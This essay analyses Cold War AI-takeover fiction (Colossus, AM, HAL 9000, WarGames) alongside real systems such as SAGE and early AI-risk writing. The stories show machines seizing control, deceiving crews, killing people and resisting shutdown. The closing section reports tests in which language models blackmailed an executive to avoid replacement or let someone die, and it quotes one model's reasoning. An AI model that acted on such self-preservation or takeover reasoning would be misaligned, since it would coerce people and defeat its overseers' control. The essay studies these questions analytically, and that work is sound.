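# Computer-takeover fiction of the Cold War: Colossus, HAL 9000, AM and WarGames

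## The four stories and the Cold War computers behind them

Computer-takeover fiction is science fiction in which a machine comes to rule or harm the people it was meant to serve. Its best-known Cold War examples are four stories from between 1966 and 1983: the novel *Colossus* and its film version, the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the film *WarGames*. In all four, people give a computer control of weapons or life support before anything goes wrong.

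*Colossus* came first, in 1966. D. F. Jones, a British novelist who had been a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, wrote about a computer that an American government builds to run its defences, with sole control of its nuclear missiles. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" followed in 1967. Its computer, AM, began as a system for running a world war too complex for human commanders, and it now controls the underground world where the last five people live, including their food. *2001*, which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, came out in 1968. Its computer, HAL 9000, runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter, including the systems that keep the crew alive. Joseph Sargent's film of Jones's novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, was released in 1970. An article on Pocketmags suggests that the box-office success of *2001* probably led Universal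 Pictures to buy the rights. In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), the computer is the WOPR, short for War Operation Plan Response and also known as Joshua. The US military built it to simulate nuclear wars, one after another, and then connected it to the launch controls of real missiles.

### Minutes to decide

Three of the four computers are military, and their purpose is deterrence, which means preventing a nuclear attack by making sure the attacker would be destroyed in return. A Soviet leader had a reason not to bomb New York if he knew that Moscow would be destroyed in response.

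The threat only works if retaliation is close to certain, and missiles made it less certain. A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour, and radar picks it up only partway through the flight, so a president might have 15 minutes or less to judge the warning and give an order. The president might also hesitate, or already be dead. A computer seems to solve both problems. Strategists can go further and make a system fail-deadly, which means that disabling it triggers the attack. A missile base that fires automatically when it loses contact with headquarters is fail-deadly. An enemy gains nothing by killing the commanders of such a base, which strengthens deterrence, but nobody can safely switch the system off.

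When *Colossus* appeared, a real computer network called SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, had been tracking aircraft over North America for eight years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the US Air Force had set up to develop SAGE, traces the project to the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. American radars dated from the Second World War and stood too far apart to detect low-flying bombers. A committee under the MIT physicist George Valley calculated that a Soviet bomber would have to fly low for only about a tenth of its journey. It would therefore lose little range, and could reach almost every American city. Defending against such bombers required many radars placed close together, and a computer to combine their reports while the bombers were still in the air. Valley rang several computer manufacturers, who took him for a crackpot. He found a suitable computer at MIT, where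 engineers had started building Whirlwind for a flight simulator and were about to lose their funding.

The first SAGE centre went into service in New Jersey in July 1958. Its computer weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes.

### What SAGE left to people

An Air Force film of the period shows an interception step by step. Radars send their readings to a Direction Center, where the computer turns them into moving tracks on a screen. Operators pass any tracks they cannot account for to an identification section, which judges whether they are hostile. A senior officer assesses the threat, and a Weapons Director decides to send fighters. An Intercept Director then supervises the fight from a console while the computer sends steering signals to the aircraft and afterwards guides them home. People therefore decided what was an enemy and whether to shoot, while the computer did the arithmetic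 and much of the steering.

The film was publicity, but a SAGE engineer confirmed its main point. At a public lecture transcribed in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), an audience member asked whether SAGE could launch weapons without human intervention. Les Earnest, who had worked on the system, said it could not, because a Weapons Director had to designate the target and hand it to an Intercept Director, who launched the weapon. This arrangement is now described as having a human in the loop, meaning a person whose decision is required before a system can act. Paul Edwards, a historian of Cold War computing who was also on the panel, added that SAGE's designers had considered automatic launch.

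Earnest also recalled leading the team that certified the Bomarc, a SAGE-controlled anti-aircraft missile, to carry a nuclear warhead. The rule was that a rogue launch should take at least two berserk people. One engineer noticed that if operators sent the missiles practice firing commands and then turned the switch from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, every one of them would rise and fire. Boeing quickly fixed that. The team also found a small box at the launch site that switched to a backup telephone line when the main line failed. If the backup was dead too, the box amplified the noise on it into a random stream of digits, and the team calculated that a valid firing command would appear in a little over two minutes. A real launch also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a set time, and the noise was very unlikely to produce all three, so the missile would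 stand up and then abort. Earnest said this happened in suburban Washington two weeks after his report on the fault came out.

The two-person rule governed one route to a launch, but the wiring had opened another. This did not require an intelligent machine, or even a faulty computer. Cutting both lines moved the missile closer to firing, so the wiring was also a small, accidental step towards fail-deadly design.

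SAGE probably failed as a defence. Edwards told the same audience that an enemy could easily have jammed it and that many of its tests had been fudged. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles by the time the network was completed in 1963. The museum also has console parts on which operators had pencilled remarks such as "Don't you feel useless". SAGE did succeed as a spectacle. Earnest described dim rooms of glowing blue consoles that became a showcase for generals and congressmen, until everyone had decided that "this is the way to run a war". According to Volmar's (2019) dissertation on these systems, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, the Air Force began nearly two dozen military command systems in the late 1950s, most of them descended in some way from SAGE.

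### The closed world

Edwards has given the fullest account of how such systems and the fiction are connected. He takes the phrase "closed world" from a Shakespeare critic, who used it for plays set inside a castle or walled city, where the action consists of attempts to get in or out. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (Edwards, 1995), the closed world is the Cold War globe, a single sealed space in which the United States tried to watch and manage everything. Computers were the tools for doing so and also symbolized the hope that it could be done.

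His example of a real closed world is Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972, when most of these stories came out. The Air Force scattered sensors, some disguised as twigs or animal droppings, along the supply routes through southern Laos. When a sensor detected an engine or the smell of urine, computers at a centre in Thailand calculated where the target was heading, and jets flew to that square of the map under automatic guidance. The computers could also release the bombs. The sequence normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A 1971 Senate report noted that the previous year's claims alone greatly exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam.

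Igloo White automated about as much of the killing as any system of its time. The problem was that the people in charge believed what their screens showed, not that a computer disobeyed them. This failure is less dramatic than those in the stories, though *WarGames* comes close to it, and Edwards compares the film's command centre under Cheyenne Mountain with Igloo White's in Thailand.

Edwards's longer study, *The closed world* (1996), extends the argument to the all-seeing, bodiless intelligence of *2001*, and according to a review in Tech Monitor, it also uses the film of *Colossus* as a case. Edwards claims that the command centres and the fictions came out of one culture and reinforced it. This is a looser claim than saying that Jones or Kubrick copied a particular machine, and probably a safer one. The *Colossus* film has at least a physical connection to real computers, because its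 set used hardware from the manufacturer Control Data. Hackaday (2024) repeats a rumour that the company kept the equipment under guard and had air conditioning installed on the sound stage to protect it.

### Two warnings from scientists

Some scientists were worried as well. The most pointed warning came from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960), argues against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, so people will always be able to step in and correct it.

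Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that such machines escape their makers' full control. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a program that wins at checkers can still only move pieces, and its owner can pull the plug. His stronger point is that a machine works faster than people can follow, so they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished, when it is too late to stop it.

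Wiener then applied this to nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well come to control the nuclear button. Fighting enough nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first, so their programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as spoken. He concluded that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irreversibly to interrupt, they had better check beforehand that they have given it the aim they really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

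Researchers now call the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend "alignment". Wiener's own peacetime example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. It bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, whereas an aligned program would stop production when the bottles stopped selling.

Wiener had a second worry in the article, which does not depend on a badly stated purpose. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A clever machine with good orders could still come to dominate its owners, as he supposed clever Greek slaves had often dominated their Roman masters. He did not explain how this would happen beyond making the comparison.

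I. J. Good was a British statistician who later advised Kubrick on *2001*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

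Good then writes, in a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*: "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." "This point" refers to the whole preceding sentence, which includes both the claim about the last invention and the proviso about control. Good finished the text in May 1964, so the science fiction he had in mind was older than any of the four stories.

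Good's "seldom" was fair, since Wiener had raised the matter of control four years before and Alan Turing had raised it in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing as writing that people should feel greatly humbled even if they kept thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. Good himself had been blunter in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do so.

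### Older machines, and newer ones

Stories about artificial beings turning on people predate the Cold War. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about manufactured workers who rise up against their masters and nearly exterminate them. The robots win by force of numbers, whereas the Cold War computers start with power that people have given them, such as control of the missiles or the air supply.

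Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a closer ancestor. In it, four Machines that manage the world's economy begin to make small, puzzling errors. The errors turn out to be deliberate, and they damage the careers and businesses of people who want the Machines gone. The Machines have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them, so they secretly protect their own position. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, finds this reassuring, and the story presents it as benign.

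The Machines are protecting an instrumental goal, one sought because it helps achieve almost any other. Staying switched on and gaining resources are examples, since a machine cannot run an economy or win a war while switched off. The Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed the "robot rebellion" out of resentment as science fiction. It held that the likelier danger was indifference, since people need scarce resources to survive and an AI might have other uses for those resources. Rebellion out of resentment is a reasonable description of *R.U.R.*, but Asimov had written a magazine story in 1950 about machines that hold on to power without any resentment.

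The stories now have a more direct connection with real machines, through the text used to train language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and now also used for tasks such as writing software. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, for example the next word in a review of *2001*. Later stages, called post-training, shape its conduct, for example by rewarding answers that people find helpful and honest. The pretraining text contains a good deal about computers that turn on their makers, and researchers have begun to ask whether this affects how the models behave.

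These plots are commonly summarized as "takeover by cold logic", but the fictional machines don't all fit that description neatly. It implies a machine that reasons correctly from its orders to a result its makers would never have accepted, as Wiener's war-game machine would. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls Colossus both emotionless and arrogant in the same sentence, and contrasts it with a "neurotic" HAL. Ellison's AM is famous for its hatred.

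## Colossus and AM: war computers that join with the enemy's

Colossus and AM both begin as one side's computer in a conflict between great powers, and both become far more dangerous after joining with the enemy's computer. Colossus then governs the world, while AM kills almost everyone. Jones describes Colossus's rise in enough detail for readers to check each step, and at almost every step somebody gives the machine what it needs.

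### How Colossus takes over

In the film, Colossus is sealed deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. The President gives it control of the missiles because he expects a logical, unemotional and impregnable computer to make the country safer, and in the novel he is also glad to be rid of the burden. A 1967 Kirkus review quotes his announcement that the defence of the free world is now "the responsibility of a machine", and the assurance that "no human being can touch Colossus". The plan makes some sense, since an enemy cannot bribe or blackmail a machine. But the defences that keep out Soviet agents also keep out Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus and had doubts about giving it so much power.

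At first Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them, according to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an analysis of the film's technology. It can listen to almost everything, because its builders gave it more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices. Its first message in the film is "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM", followed by the coordinates of Guardian, a Soviet computer built for the same job. The CIA had seen signs of a large Soviet project but had not worked out what it was. Forbin, who by then has no way of switching Colossus off, remarks that it may be built better than its builders thought.

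Colossus next asks for a communications link to Guardian because it cannot build one itself. In the novel, Forbin thinks the request fits Colossus's defensive mission, and in the film, the President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The Soviet government also agrees. The computers begin with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. A few hours later, Forbin's scientists find a new result about gravitation in the printout. The machines then adopt their own language, which no human can follow. Their advantage is speed, and the humans' mistake is leaving the line open when they can no longer read the messages.

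The two governments eventually cut the line, fearing that the machines are trading military secrets. When both machines demand it back and the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The computers control the missile defences as well as the missiles, so the governments can only reconnect them. In the novel the leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, although the explosions still kill thousands. In the film Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that the Soviets were trying to restore the link but ran out of time. Both governments then lie to the press, the Americans reporting a missile test that went off course and the Soviets a meteorite, so the public does not know there is anything to resist.

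The link is now fail-deadly, since disconnecting it sets off an attack, although nobody designed it that way. Colossus now uses the threat meant for Moscow against its own makers as well.

From this point, Colossus acts largely through people who fear it. In the film, Forbin travels to Europe for a secret meeting with Guardian's designer, Kuprin. Colossus finds out, and Soviet agents kill Kuprin because the computers threaten to destroy Moscow if they don't. Technicians install cameras and microphones around Forbin and in the missile silos, and they build Colossus a loudspeaker to its specifications. To get time unobserved, Forbin pretends that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, negotiates how many nights a week they may spend together in private, and uses those nights to pass messages to his team.

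The team tries two ways of regaining control. In the film, programmers feed Colossus an altered test program that they hope will overload it, and Colossus has them executed. The slower plan is to replace the triggers in the warheads with fakes during maintenance, which depends on Colossus not noticing the swaps even though it has cameras in the silos. This seems to get easier when Colossus orders both countries to re-aim their missiles at the rest of the world, because it needs technicians to do the work. Colossus lets the team think the plan is succeeding, then detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands. In the novel, it sets off one warhead in an American silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as a punishment.

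In the film's worldwide broadcast, quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, Colossus offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It also orders the construction of an even larger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, where half a million people must leave to make room for it. Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it. In the film he answers "Never!", but the last word of the novel is "Never?"

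### Does "prevent war" lead to world rule?

Colossus claims to have done what it was built to do. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes its justification: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." A review in Strange Horizons adds that people start wars, so a machine that has to guarantee peace must be able to control them. The Next Reel's *Colossus*, a podcast episode on the film, finds the machine frightening because it did exactly what its makers asked, without malfunctioning.

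An order to prevent war does not by itself call for new physics, loudspeakers or a bigger computer on Crete. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early statement of the argument from instrumental goals, helps explain why Colossus pursues them. Omohundro argued that, whatever its aim, a sufficiently capable system will tend to improve itself, gather resources, protect itself and keep its aim from being changed, unless its designers take steps to prevent this. Reprogramming a system defeats its old aim as surely as switching it off does. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off.

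Most of what Colossus does fits this pattern. The link to Guardian gives it knowledge, the missiles are a resource, the cameras protect it from Forbin, and the new computer is a form of self-improvement. Sci-fi Interfaces gives a similar list and adds that Forbin's team had done nothing to guard against any of it. On this account, Colossus does not need ambition or malice to act this way, because if its aim is to prevent war, any missile it does not control is a problem, and so is anyone who might take the missiles back.

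Jones and the film-makers still have to assume a good deal, beginning with the machine's aim. The President in the novel announces a machine for defending the nation and the free world. This is a narrower job than preventing war everywhere, and a machine that was doing it would not fire a missile at Los Angeles. If Forbin programmed only the narrower aim, Colossus has changed its aim, which Omohundro argues a capable machine would avoid doing. Colossus can be read as doing what it was asked only if Forbin programmed the wider aim, and in that case he made the mistake that Wiener had warned about six years earlier.

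It is also odd to call nuclear strikes on two countries a way of preventing war. Perhaps Colossus doesn't count its own attacks as war, or perhaps it is comparing death tolls. Sci-fi Interfaces argues that because wars have killed somewhere between 150 million and a billion people, a machine that considers only totals might readily accept a million deaths to end war. But that calculation depends on the machine's forecasts, and the film gives little reason to trust them. The same analysis points out that the characters talk about Colossus's intelligence more than the audience sees it. Early on, Markham is impressed that Colossus switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, which any simple automatic system could do. The real superpowers also got through the Cold War without a nuclear war and without a Colossus, although we can't judge from one lucky outcome how safe they were.

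The merger is harder to explain than the strikes. Each computer was built to threaten the other's country. They might well bargain, since both could gain from it, but a machine that protects its aim has a strong reason not to merge with one that has the opposite aim. The merger makes sense if both machines already had peace itself as their aim, or if they could agree on a joint aim and each be sure that the other would keep to it. In the film, Colossus announces that the two have become one. This conflicts with *Colossus*, an essay about the film on the University of Southern California's Scalar site, which says that Colossus destroys Guardian and takes over both arsenals. The essay's version would remove the difficulty.

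The same essay finds the premise implausible because it requires both superpowers to give a computer irrevocable control of their missiles. Sci-fi Interfaces finds the plot quite believable except for the missing off switch. Good's proviso about control was already in print, and SAGE had kept a human in the loop. The premise is a little more plausible than these critics suggest, since a machine that nobody can stop does strengthen deterrence. But a country could get most of that benefit by giving launch authority to several officers in separate bunkers.

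### Peace or autonomy

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the film as a defence of human folly, arguing that it is better to stay human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to give up autonomy to machines. This is compatible with The Next Reel's view, because people can get what they asked for and hate it, but the two readings suggest different remedies. If the fault lies in what the makers asked for, as The Next Reel has it, a more careful order might have prevented the disaster. The Encyclopedia's reading implies that no wording would have helped, because any machine able to enforce peace has to be able to overrule people.

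There is some case for Colossus's use of force. Sci-fi Interfaces observes that people already accept force used for someone's own good, as when a parent drags a toddler away from a busy road, and that evidence alone often fails to make people act, as with climate change. The site objects mainly to Colossus's methods. A humane machine would show people its forecasts, go through the alternatives and explain why it was sure, whereas Colossus makes demands and kills people when they don't comply. The toddler comparison is also weaker than it looks, because parents answer to other adults and toddlers grow up, while Colossus answers to nobody and offers Forbin no date for handing power back.

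The Encyclopedia's reading suits the film better than the books. In the film, Forbin refuses with "Never!", but in the novel Jones writes "Never?", leaving open whether people might come to accept the machine, or even love it. He continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Forbin dies destroying a device that collects the Earth's oxygen for Mars, and Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

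### What an invented case can prove

Even a perfectly consistent plot would not show that a takeover is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made this objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was tired of discussions of AI that began with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. The participants knew the films were fiction, but they still started from them and did not move far enough away. Storytellers choose events because they make a good story, not to forecast the future. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilization replacing it. Such an ending might be quite possible, but it would make a poor film.

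Many features of *Colossus* are there for the audience. The machine makes speeches because a film needs a villain who talks, and it allows Forbin private evenings because the hero needs somewhere to plot. The book shows what Jones could imagine, so a reader who finishes it more worried about defence computers has gained no new evidence about how they behave.

An invented case can expose a gap in a design. The President claims that a sealed and incorruptible computer will make the world safer, which assumes that nobody will ever need to get back in. One coherent example of such a need, real or invented, shows that the design has no answer to it. Engineers often reason this way. One man noticed that SAGE's operators could launch every Bomarc by turning a switch at the wrong moment, and Boeing fixed the problem although this had not happened.

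An example has to be coherent, so some parts of *Colossus* are more useful than others. Designers can learn little from the merger and the shifting aim, which are too vague. Sealing the computer inside a mountain and giving it the missile defences as well as the missiles are real flaws, because each leaves people with no fallback if they have misjudged the machine.

### AM

In "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the Cold War becomes a third world war, and China, Russia and the United States each build a computer underground to run their part of it. In the passage that LitCharts' *Humanity vs Technology* reproduces, a character lists the Chinese AM, the Russian AM and the "Yankee AM", then says only that "one day AM woke up and knew who he was, and he linked himself". He doesn't say that one machine woke first or conquered the others, although plot summaries often describe the American computer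 as waking first and absorbing the other two.

Colossus had to ask for its link, and two governments could have refused, but AM links itself to the enemy's computers without asking. The human decisions that matter in AM's story come earlier, when all three powers keep adding to their computers until the machinery runs through the entire planet. Once AM is awake, it uses its weapons to kill everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

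The story opens in the five captives' 109th year inside AM, according to LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. AM keeps them from dying or killing themselves, half starves them, and reshapes their bodies and minds. One of them, Nimdok, gets the idea that there is canned food in the ice caverns. They travel a hundred miles and find it, but have nothing to open the cans with. In the fight that follows, Ted, the narrator, realizes that AM can prevent suicide but cannot stop them from killing one another. He and Ellen, the only woman in the group, kill the other three with spikes of ice, and then he kills her. AM cannot revive them, so it turns Ted into a soft, slow creature that has no mouth and cannot harm itself.

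The argument from instrumental goals might explain why AM would kill people who could switch it off, but it doesn't explain why AM takes the trouble to keep five harmless people alive for more than a century when they contribute nothing to any other aim. AM's own reason is hatred. In a speech reproduced in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM tells Ted that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that if the word "hate" were engraved on every nanoangstrom of them, that would not equal a billionth of what it feels.

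Ellison explained AM's hatred in a 2013 interview. He said AM has a mind and great powers, but can't go anywhere or do anything because it is made of plates, steel and gauges. He compared it to "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention", and said it takes revenge on humanity for this. Ted reaches a similar conclusion in the story. This psychology is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why a computer built to run a war would want to go anywhere or mind being unable to. AM's helplessness is also hard to reconcile with its ability to rebuild human bodies and create a bird whose wings raise hurricanes.

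AM's hatred makes more sense in religious terms than in technical ones. Charles Brady's 1976 article *The Computer as a Symbol of God* calls the story a "macabre Exodus", and Ellison's text supports the comparison. The five survivors wander through a wilderness that AM controls, eat the disgusting manna it provides, and see it appear as a burning bush. If AM is a merciless god that people have made for themselves, Ellison does not need to explain its programming, and the story is a poor guide to how a real computer might fail.

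Ted is also an unreliable narrator. He insists that AM has left his mind alone, but AM has made him paranoid, and he is convinced that the others hate him. Almost everything the reader learns about AM comes from him. The exceptions are strips of punched teleprinter tape that Ellison placed between the sections in later editions. Decoded, they read "I think, therefore I am" in English and Latin, with no mention of hatred.

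If Ted is right about AM, it began as Colossus did, as a war computer that joined with its enemies' machines, but it has a different motive. Colossus kills people who interfere with its plan for peace and wants the rest to prosper. AM acts out of hatred and wants only to make the five suffer.

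## HAL 9000: contradictory orders, and AI models that have read such stories

HAL 9000 controls much less than Colossus or AM. It runs one spaceship, with two astronauts awake and three in hibernation. In the film, HAL tells the mission commander, Dave Bowman, that it suspects there are "some extremely odd things about this mission". Moments later it reports that a part in the communications antenna is about to fail. Bowman fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it. When an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake, HAL blames human error.

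Bowman and his crewmate Frank Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL can't hear them, to discuss disconnecting HAL. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL kills him, and while Bowman is out retrieving the body, HAL cuts off the life support of the three sleepers. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock, without a helmet, and pulls out HAL's memory modules one at a time while HAL tells him it is afraid. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman learns that the ship is going to Jupiter because an alien object buried on the Moon has sent a signal there. HAL had known this all along and kept it from him.

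### Why HAL kills

HAL tells Bowman that it is shutting him out because "this mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it" and because it knows that he and Poole were planning to disconnect it (dialogue reproduced in Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*). This is the argument from instrumental goals again, and it accounts for the killings fairly well. It doesn't account for HAL's false report about the antenna, which HAL made before anyone had threatened it, and the film never explains that report.

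Clarke explained HAL's behaviour in the novel he wrote alongside the film. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes the main passages in his essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997), later excerpted in the MIT Press Reader as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020). HAL suffers from "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth", and begins to make mistakes but cannot see that anything is wrong with it. When the astronauts threaten to disconnect it, it decides to remove "the source of his frustrations" and carry on alone.

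Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), explains HAL's behaviour more explicitly. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, works out that HAL was built to report information fully and truthfully, but that officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose. HAL could obey both instructions by killing the crew.

HAL's orders can be reduced to two rules. HAL must never conceal information from the crew, and it must never tell them the purpose of the mission.

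| What HAL does | Rule 1: conceal nothing | Rule 2: keep the purpose secret | Crew alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the astronauts | Kept | Broken | Yes |
| Says nothing, or lies | Broken | Kept | Yes |
| Kills everyone aboard | Kept | Kept | No |

The last row satisfies both rules because logicians count any statement about every member of an empty group as true. If a house has no children, for example, it is true that every child in the house is asleep. Likewise, if the ship has no crew, HAL conceals nothing from any crew member and tells none of them the secret. A program that searched for a way to satisfy both rules would find only the empty ship, and would need no malice or fear to do so.

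The missing rule is that the crew must live. Nobody wrote it down because no human officer would need to be told. Adding it blocks the murders but doesn't resolve the contradiction, since HAL then has no permitted action. HAL might also avoid the conflict in another harmful way, by putting Bowman and Poole into hibernation with the others so that nobody is awake to deceive. A better fix is to specify which rule takes priority, or to weaken rule 1 from "conceal nothing" to "never lie", so that HAL can answer that it isn't allowed to discuss the subject. HAL's makers could also have let it tell Mission Control that its orders conflicted.

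Wiener had worried about a machine with a single, badly stated purpose. Clarke's example illustrates how two clear instructions can also be dangerous together, particularly when different people write them without checking each other's.

Kubrick's own account of HAL's breakdown does not mention conflicting orders. In *The Film Director as Superstar*, by the critic Joseph Gelmis, who interviewed him in 1968 and corresponded with him into 1969, Kubrick says that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He adds that most advanced computer theorists expected a machine that was cleverer than people, and could learn from experience, to develop emotions such as fear and envy. He says such a machine could have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did. Kubrick's advisers included Marvin Minsky, who directed AI research at MIT, and I. J. Good, although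 Good's 1965 warning about control did not depend on machines having emotions.

HAL's makers have told it that 9000 computers do not make mistakes, which helps explain this kind of breakdown. If HAL believes them, it must conclude that a part that tests as sound was tested badly, and that two astronauts who want to disconnect an infallible computer are a danger to the mission. Dennett thinks the claim of infallibility is the weakest point in the story. HAL is a heuristic program, which saves time by making good guesses instead of checking every possibility, so it will sometimes be wrong.

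Clarke explains why HAL made its first mistake, and Kubrick explains why it reacted so badly to being caught. Clarke's account suggests that HAL needed better orders, but in Kubrick's, HAL could break down even if its orders were perfectly consistent. In Clarke's *2010*, Chandra treats HAL more honestly, telling it that the crew's escape will mean its destruction, and HAL helps them anyway.

### Who is to blame

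The essay that Dennett and Stork republished starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty mind. A killer needs a purpose, a belief or at least negligence to be guilty of a crime, but doesn't need to feel anything. Dennett argues that even a chess computer has purposes and beliefs in a thin sense. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, plainly "wanted" to win. But it couldn't think about its own beliefs and wishes, which Dennett considers necessary for moral responsibility. HAL appears to have this ability, since it complains of suspicions that it can't put out of its mind. The same ability lets HAL deceive people, and perhaps itself.

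HAL is therefore a candidate for blame, and Dennett considers the excuses a human defendant might offer. If the stress of the mission had unbalanced HAL, it could plead diminished responsibility, the excuse that Kubrick's account supports. If its training had left it unable to respond to reasons, it would resemble a brainwashed cult member. Dennett is most interested in duress. Bowman removes HAL's memory modules without destroying them, so Dennett would call the disconnection assault rather than murder. But HAL may not have known that the disconnection could be reversed. In that case it was defending what it took to be its life, and its trainers share the blame for not telling it.

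This argument works better for Poole than for the three sleepers, who weren't threatening anybody. Dennett also argues that HAL may have believed that the mission would fail without it and mattered more than anything else, which might cover the sleepers' deaths. But HAL's makers should have ruled out that belief. On Clarke's account, much of the blame belongs to whoever ordered the secrecy, and the two versions of *2010* differ on who that was. In the novel, Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, gives the order, while the 1984 film clears Floyd and blames the White House.

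### The blackmail test

Dennett expected a future HAL to have a humanoid body and learn about the world as a child does, by playing with real things. The AI models that now come closest to HAL learned mostly from text, including text about HAL.

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests that put 16 language models from several developers in a similar position. Nolan (2025) describes the set-up in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. A model works for a fictional company and learns from its internal emails that the company is about to replace it, and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an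 executive die.

The researchers called the extreme version "extremely contrived", and they had deliberately made the models choose between failing and doing harm. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would try this in an ordinary office.

Some of the models' written reasoning is very close to HAL's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model instructed to serve American interests writes that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It writes that using the affair might count as blackmail, but decides to use it.

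### Anthropic's explanation and its new training

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, considered three causes. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour while training Claude to be helpful and harmless. The behaviour might have spread from another part of post-training, such as training for skill at tasks. Or post-training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last explanation because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model was acting on its own with access to email.

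On their account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as it expects an AI in such a story would. They think it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In a broader public summary on X, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

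The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar temptations, using about 10,000 examples in which the model turned down an unethical shortcut. Its average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values. A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, even though in those the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Claude apparently learned more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it.

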